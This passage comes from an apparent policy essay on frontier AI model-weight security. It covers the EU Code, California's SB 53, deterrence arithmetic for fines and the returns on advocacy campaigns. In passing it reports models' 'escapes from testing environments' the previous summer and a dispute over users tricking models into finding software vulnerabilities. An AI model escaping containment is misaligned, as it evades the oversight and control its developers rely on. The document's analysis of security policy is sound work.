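The new policy is also evidence in favour of a minimum standard. Anthropic promises a significant effort to match a competitor's more effective protections if it can do so at a similar cost, so a law that made every rival reach SL4 would give it another reason to do the same. In effect, Anthropic has said it would accept more expensive security if its competitors did too, which is the campaigners' main argument for a legal duty.

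### When a rule matches existing practice

A law that requires what a company already does can still prevent later cuts. If a developer already spends $30 million a year on security, a rule requiring exactly that level adds no spending in the first year. But if competition would have led the company to cut the budget to $20 million in the second year, the rule is responsible for $10 million a year from then on. Someone comparing the two budgets would see no change and might wrongly conclude that the law had no effect.

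The argument that a law protects security from budget cuts is a good one for the EU's rules, because a signatory can't lawfully remove organised criminals from the list of attackers it must stop. It is weaker for SB 53, under which a company can lower its own promise before cutting the budget. Anthropic's promise to keep ASL-3 regardless of its rivals suggests that some security would survive without a law, though a company may not keep a voluntary promise made in a good year for revenue once revenue falls.

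Developers can also respond to new rules by writing documents without improving security much. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a template for a developer's framework that draws on the EU Code, SB 53 and company policies, with a key showing the source of each passage. One of its sample tiers, for a model that could carry out damaging cyberattacks by itself, calls for SL3 security. METR notes that the Code does not prescribe these tiers, that the sample safeguards may be insufficient, and that the template as a whole is not what METR would recommend if there were no regulation.

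The template is in the public domain, so developers can copy it for free. That should reduce legal bills and make frameworks easier to compare. But a developer can write down a commitment to SL3 in a few days, while building the controls costs millions. If the developer really has to comply with the text, the template is useful because it turns general legal language into a specific promise.

Whether the EU's rules will demand more than current practice depends partly on the meaning of "state of the art", the standard the Code sets for several important safety and security measures. The Future Society's *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management* (2026) objects that neither the Act nor the Code settles what makes a practice state of the art or who should help advance it. It proposes treating the state of the art as a process in which a broad group of experts takes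 part. That would be better for security than letting the leading companies define the term, since they would have little reason to choose an expensive benchmark.

AI Lab Watch, a blog that follows the companies' safety practices, found that their published plans provided for only SL3 or SL4 even for very powerful AI, and it expected the companies not to follow those plans. Anthropic's retreat on SL4 partly supports that prediction. The blog also argues that a company can't suddenly switch to SL5 when it becomes necessary. If that is right, a law that keeps every developer at today's level of security could help against criminals for years but still leave developers unprepared for attacks by states.

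### Other reasons to spend

Fear of theft is probably the largest cause of security spending, as opponents of regulation argue. Anthropic told investors that its precautions might slow its progress against competitors and affect revenue growth, but it delayed training anyway. According to AiSeek, its reasons included newly recognised security concerns and a wish to replace components from outside suppliers.

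Recruits and customers can also push a company towards better security. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking new employees to tell the companies they rejected which responsible practice had attracted them to Anthropic. Amodei writes that other companies then become much more interested in that practice, and that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. Amodei is an interested party, and this kind of pressure probably works better for visible practices than for security, much of which a company has to keep secret. Business customers may care more about security than recruits do, because a break-in that exposes the weights could also expose the customers' data.

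Listed developers also face pressure from a rule that AI safety campaigners did not bring about. The Securities and Exchange Commission adopted it in 2023, and it requires listed companies to report a serious cyberattack within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors. The theft of a leading model would very probably matter to them. A listed developer could therefore have to tell its shareholders about a theft that it need not report to California, and they could sue if it had misled them about its defences.

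A developer that wants to do classified work has to accept the government's security rules for it, whether or not Congress passes a frontier AI law. But a contract for this work may pay for a secure version of a model on a separate network without improving the protection of the copies everyone else uses.

The US government's use of export controls in June 2026 had a less certain effect on security spending. It gave developers a strong reason to avoid upsetting the government, but the dispute was about what customers could make the models do. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic called the flaws minor and said rival models could find the same software vulnerabilities without any trick. Dozens of security executives signed a letter calling the ability to find them a normal feature of models that write secure code. A company reacting to this episode would spend first on controlling what users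 can do, which has little effect on who can copy the weights.

Publicised accidents may have done more than the law to raise security spending. Anthropic's November announcement came a few months after the summer's escapes from testing environments. Amodei said that no specific incident had caused the delay, and there is no good reason to doubt him, but a series of accidents can change what a company considers prudent. Some measures that contain a model also protect its weights, so part of the money spent after the escapes should help prevent theft too.

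The campaigns may also have influenced the same decision indirectly. Amodei announced the delay in an essay that also proposed federal legislation, a few weeks after an election in which voters turned against the AI industry. According to Ortutay, one proposal was to block the training or deployment of models above certain capability thresholds "without corresponding improvements in safety and security." That goes further on security than the Anthropic proposal CSIS had examined. Amodei presented the company's voluntary measures as first steps towards the federal framework he proposed. If years of advocacy made such a law seem likely, some of Anthropic's spending is attributable to the campaigns, even though no legislature had acted.

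These causes are almost impossible to separate with only a handful of companies. Fear of theft, the share sale, the escapes, the election and the EU's new powers all affected Anthropic within about four months. Even a complete set of security budgets would show only when spending rose, not which of these causes raised it.

### What a fine can deter

Economists usually begin with a simple model of deterrence. A company that cares only about money will pay for required security if it costs less than the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it:

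C < p × F

C is the cost of the security, F the fine, and p the chance that a regulator discovers the violation and fines the company.

If proper security costs $20 million, a $1 million fine can't deter a violation even when detection is certain, because the company still saves $19 million by breaking the rule. A fine of 3% of turnover would be $900 million for a company with a turnover of $30 billion, which is enough to deter a violation if the chance of detection exceeds about 2.2% ($20 million divided by $900 million). This hypothetical turnover is realistic, since Anthropic's revenue was $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026.

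| Penalty | Largest fine | Chance of detection needed to justify $20 million of security |
|---|---|---|
| California, one violation | $1 million | Even certainty is not enough |
| New York, repeated violation | $3 million | Even certainty is not enough |
| FRONTIER Act (July text), 180 days of one violation | $180 million | 11% |
| EU, turnover of $30 billion | $900 million | 2.2% |

The comparison slightly overstates the incentive that EU fines create. Security costs money every year, but the Commission might fine a company only once. Over three years the security would cost $60 million, and the chance of detection needed to justify that spending would rise to 6.7%. Regulators also rarely start with the maximum fine. If the fine were a tenth of the maximum, $90 million, the company would need to expect a 67% chance of paying it within those three years. The Commission has not yet fined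 anyone under these rules, so nobody knows which of these numbers is closest.

It also overstates the incentive created by the American state laws, because it treats the failure to buy $20 million of security as a violation. Under those laws, a company can avoid both the fine and the expense by promising less in its plan. A larger fine might even backfire by giving lawyers a stronger reason to remove specific promises.

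If a court treated each week of a 26-week lapse as a separate violation of California's law, the maximum fine would be $26 million, and a company would have a financial reason to comply once the chance of detection exceeded 77%. A regulator without inspectors would probably have a far lower chance of detecting the lapse.

Fines are only part of what a company stands to lose. A fuller version of the sum is:

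C < p × (F + R + D) + B

R is the business lost when customers, recruits and investors learn of the violation. D is the cost of lawsuits. B is the developer's own benefit from fewer thefts, which it would receive even without the law.

For example, suppose a violation would lead to a $1 million fine, $50 million in lost business and $10 million in lawsuits, with a 20% chance of detection. The expected penalty is $12.2 million. If the developer also expects to save $10 million from fewer thefts, the total benefit is $22.2 million, which justifies spending $20 million on security. The law has changed the decision, although the fine contributes only $200,000 of the expected penalty and most of the rest comes from publicity.

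The $50 million estimate for lost business is the weak point, given how little Home Depot's customers reacted to its breach. If it were only $5 million, the total would fall to $13.2 million and the company would not buy the security. Investors may react more strongly than customers, especially now that Anthropic is a listed company, but nobody has yet seen how a stock market responds to a major violation of a frontier AI law.

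The model also assumes that managers decide on financial grounds alone. Some will obey a law because it is the law, and a security chief may win budget arguments more easily by citing a statute. A small fine could therefore have more effect than the model suggests at a company where most senior people already want better security. It would have the least effect at a company whose managers see security as an obstacle, which is where the law is most needed.

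### The return on a campaign

A donor can do a similar sum for advocacy. Take a campaign that costs $10 million and has a 20% chance of having changed the law, meaning that without it the security clause would have been missing or weaker. The clause affects six developers for three years, and each spends $5 million a year more on security. The additional spending is:

20% × 6 × 3 × $5 million = $18 million

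That is $1.80 of added security spending for each dollar spent on the campaign. If each developer spends only $0.5 million more a year, the figure is $0.18. It reaches $1 when each developer spends about $2.8 million more a year.

| Change to the $5 million case | Additional spending per campaign dollar |
|---|---|
| None | $1.80 |
| $1 million of each developer's $5 million goes on lawyers and paperwork | $1.44 |
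| Two of the six developers would have done the work anyway | $1.20 |
| A federal law overrides the clause after one year | $0.60 |
| The campaign has only a 5% chance of having changed the law | $0.45 |
| Each developer spends only $0.5 million more | $0.18 |

Several of these changes could easily happen together. With a 5% chance and $0.5 million of extra spending, the return falls to less than five cents. But a successful law could last for ten years, cover more companies as the industry grows, or become the model for another state, so a donor who counts only the first three years may miss most of the benefit.

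Revenue figures and published estimates show roughly how many developers a law covers, and the law's text shows when the duties begin. The campaign's cost is harder to establish because most grants are for general support.

The extra amount each developer spends because of the law is the most important estimate that better evidence could narrow. A researcher could count advertisements for security jobs before and after each law, or ask security managers which projects they would have cancelled without it. Evaluators working inside the companies could get better answers. CyberScoop reports that METR, SecureBio and Accenture have "employee-like access" at Anthropic, but their task is to assess the company's models and safety practices, and nobody has announced that they will study its budget. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic commit to a minimum level of staff or investment for its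 safety goals. A published minimum would give outsiders a figure to compare from year to year.

Estimates of the chance that the campaign changed the law will remain mostly a matter of judgement. Drafts, amendments and interviews can show who proposed a clause and who resisted it, but not what the legislature would have done without the campaign. Donors also risk counting the same success several times. If five organisations each claim 30% of the credit for one law, their claims add up to 150%.

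Even a reliable return of $1.80 would measure spending, not security. One developer might spend its extra $5 million on consultants who collect evidence for auditors, while another might use it to reduce the number of people who can copy the weights. Both would count as equally successful in the calculation, but only the second would make theft much harder.

To compare the money with the harm it prevents, a donor also needs to estimate how much the spending reduces the chance of theft. If a stolen model does $10 billion of damage to society, and each developer's extra $5 million a year lowers its yearly chance of losing one by 0.1 percentage points, six developers would avoid $180 million of expected damage over three years. With a 20% chance that the campaign was responsible for the spending, its share is $36 million. That exceeds the total cost of $28 million, which includes $10 million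 for the campaign and $18 million of expected spending by the companies. If the same spending lowered the chance of theft by only half as much, the campaign's share would be $18 million, and society would lose money even though the campaign still produced $1.80 of security spending per dollar.
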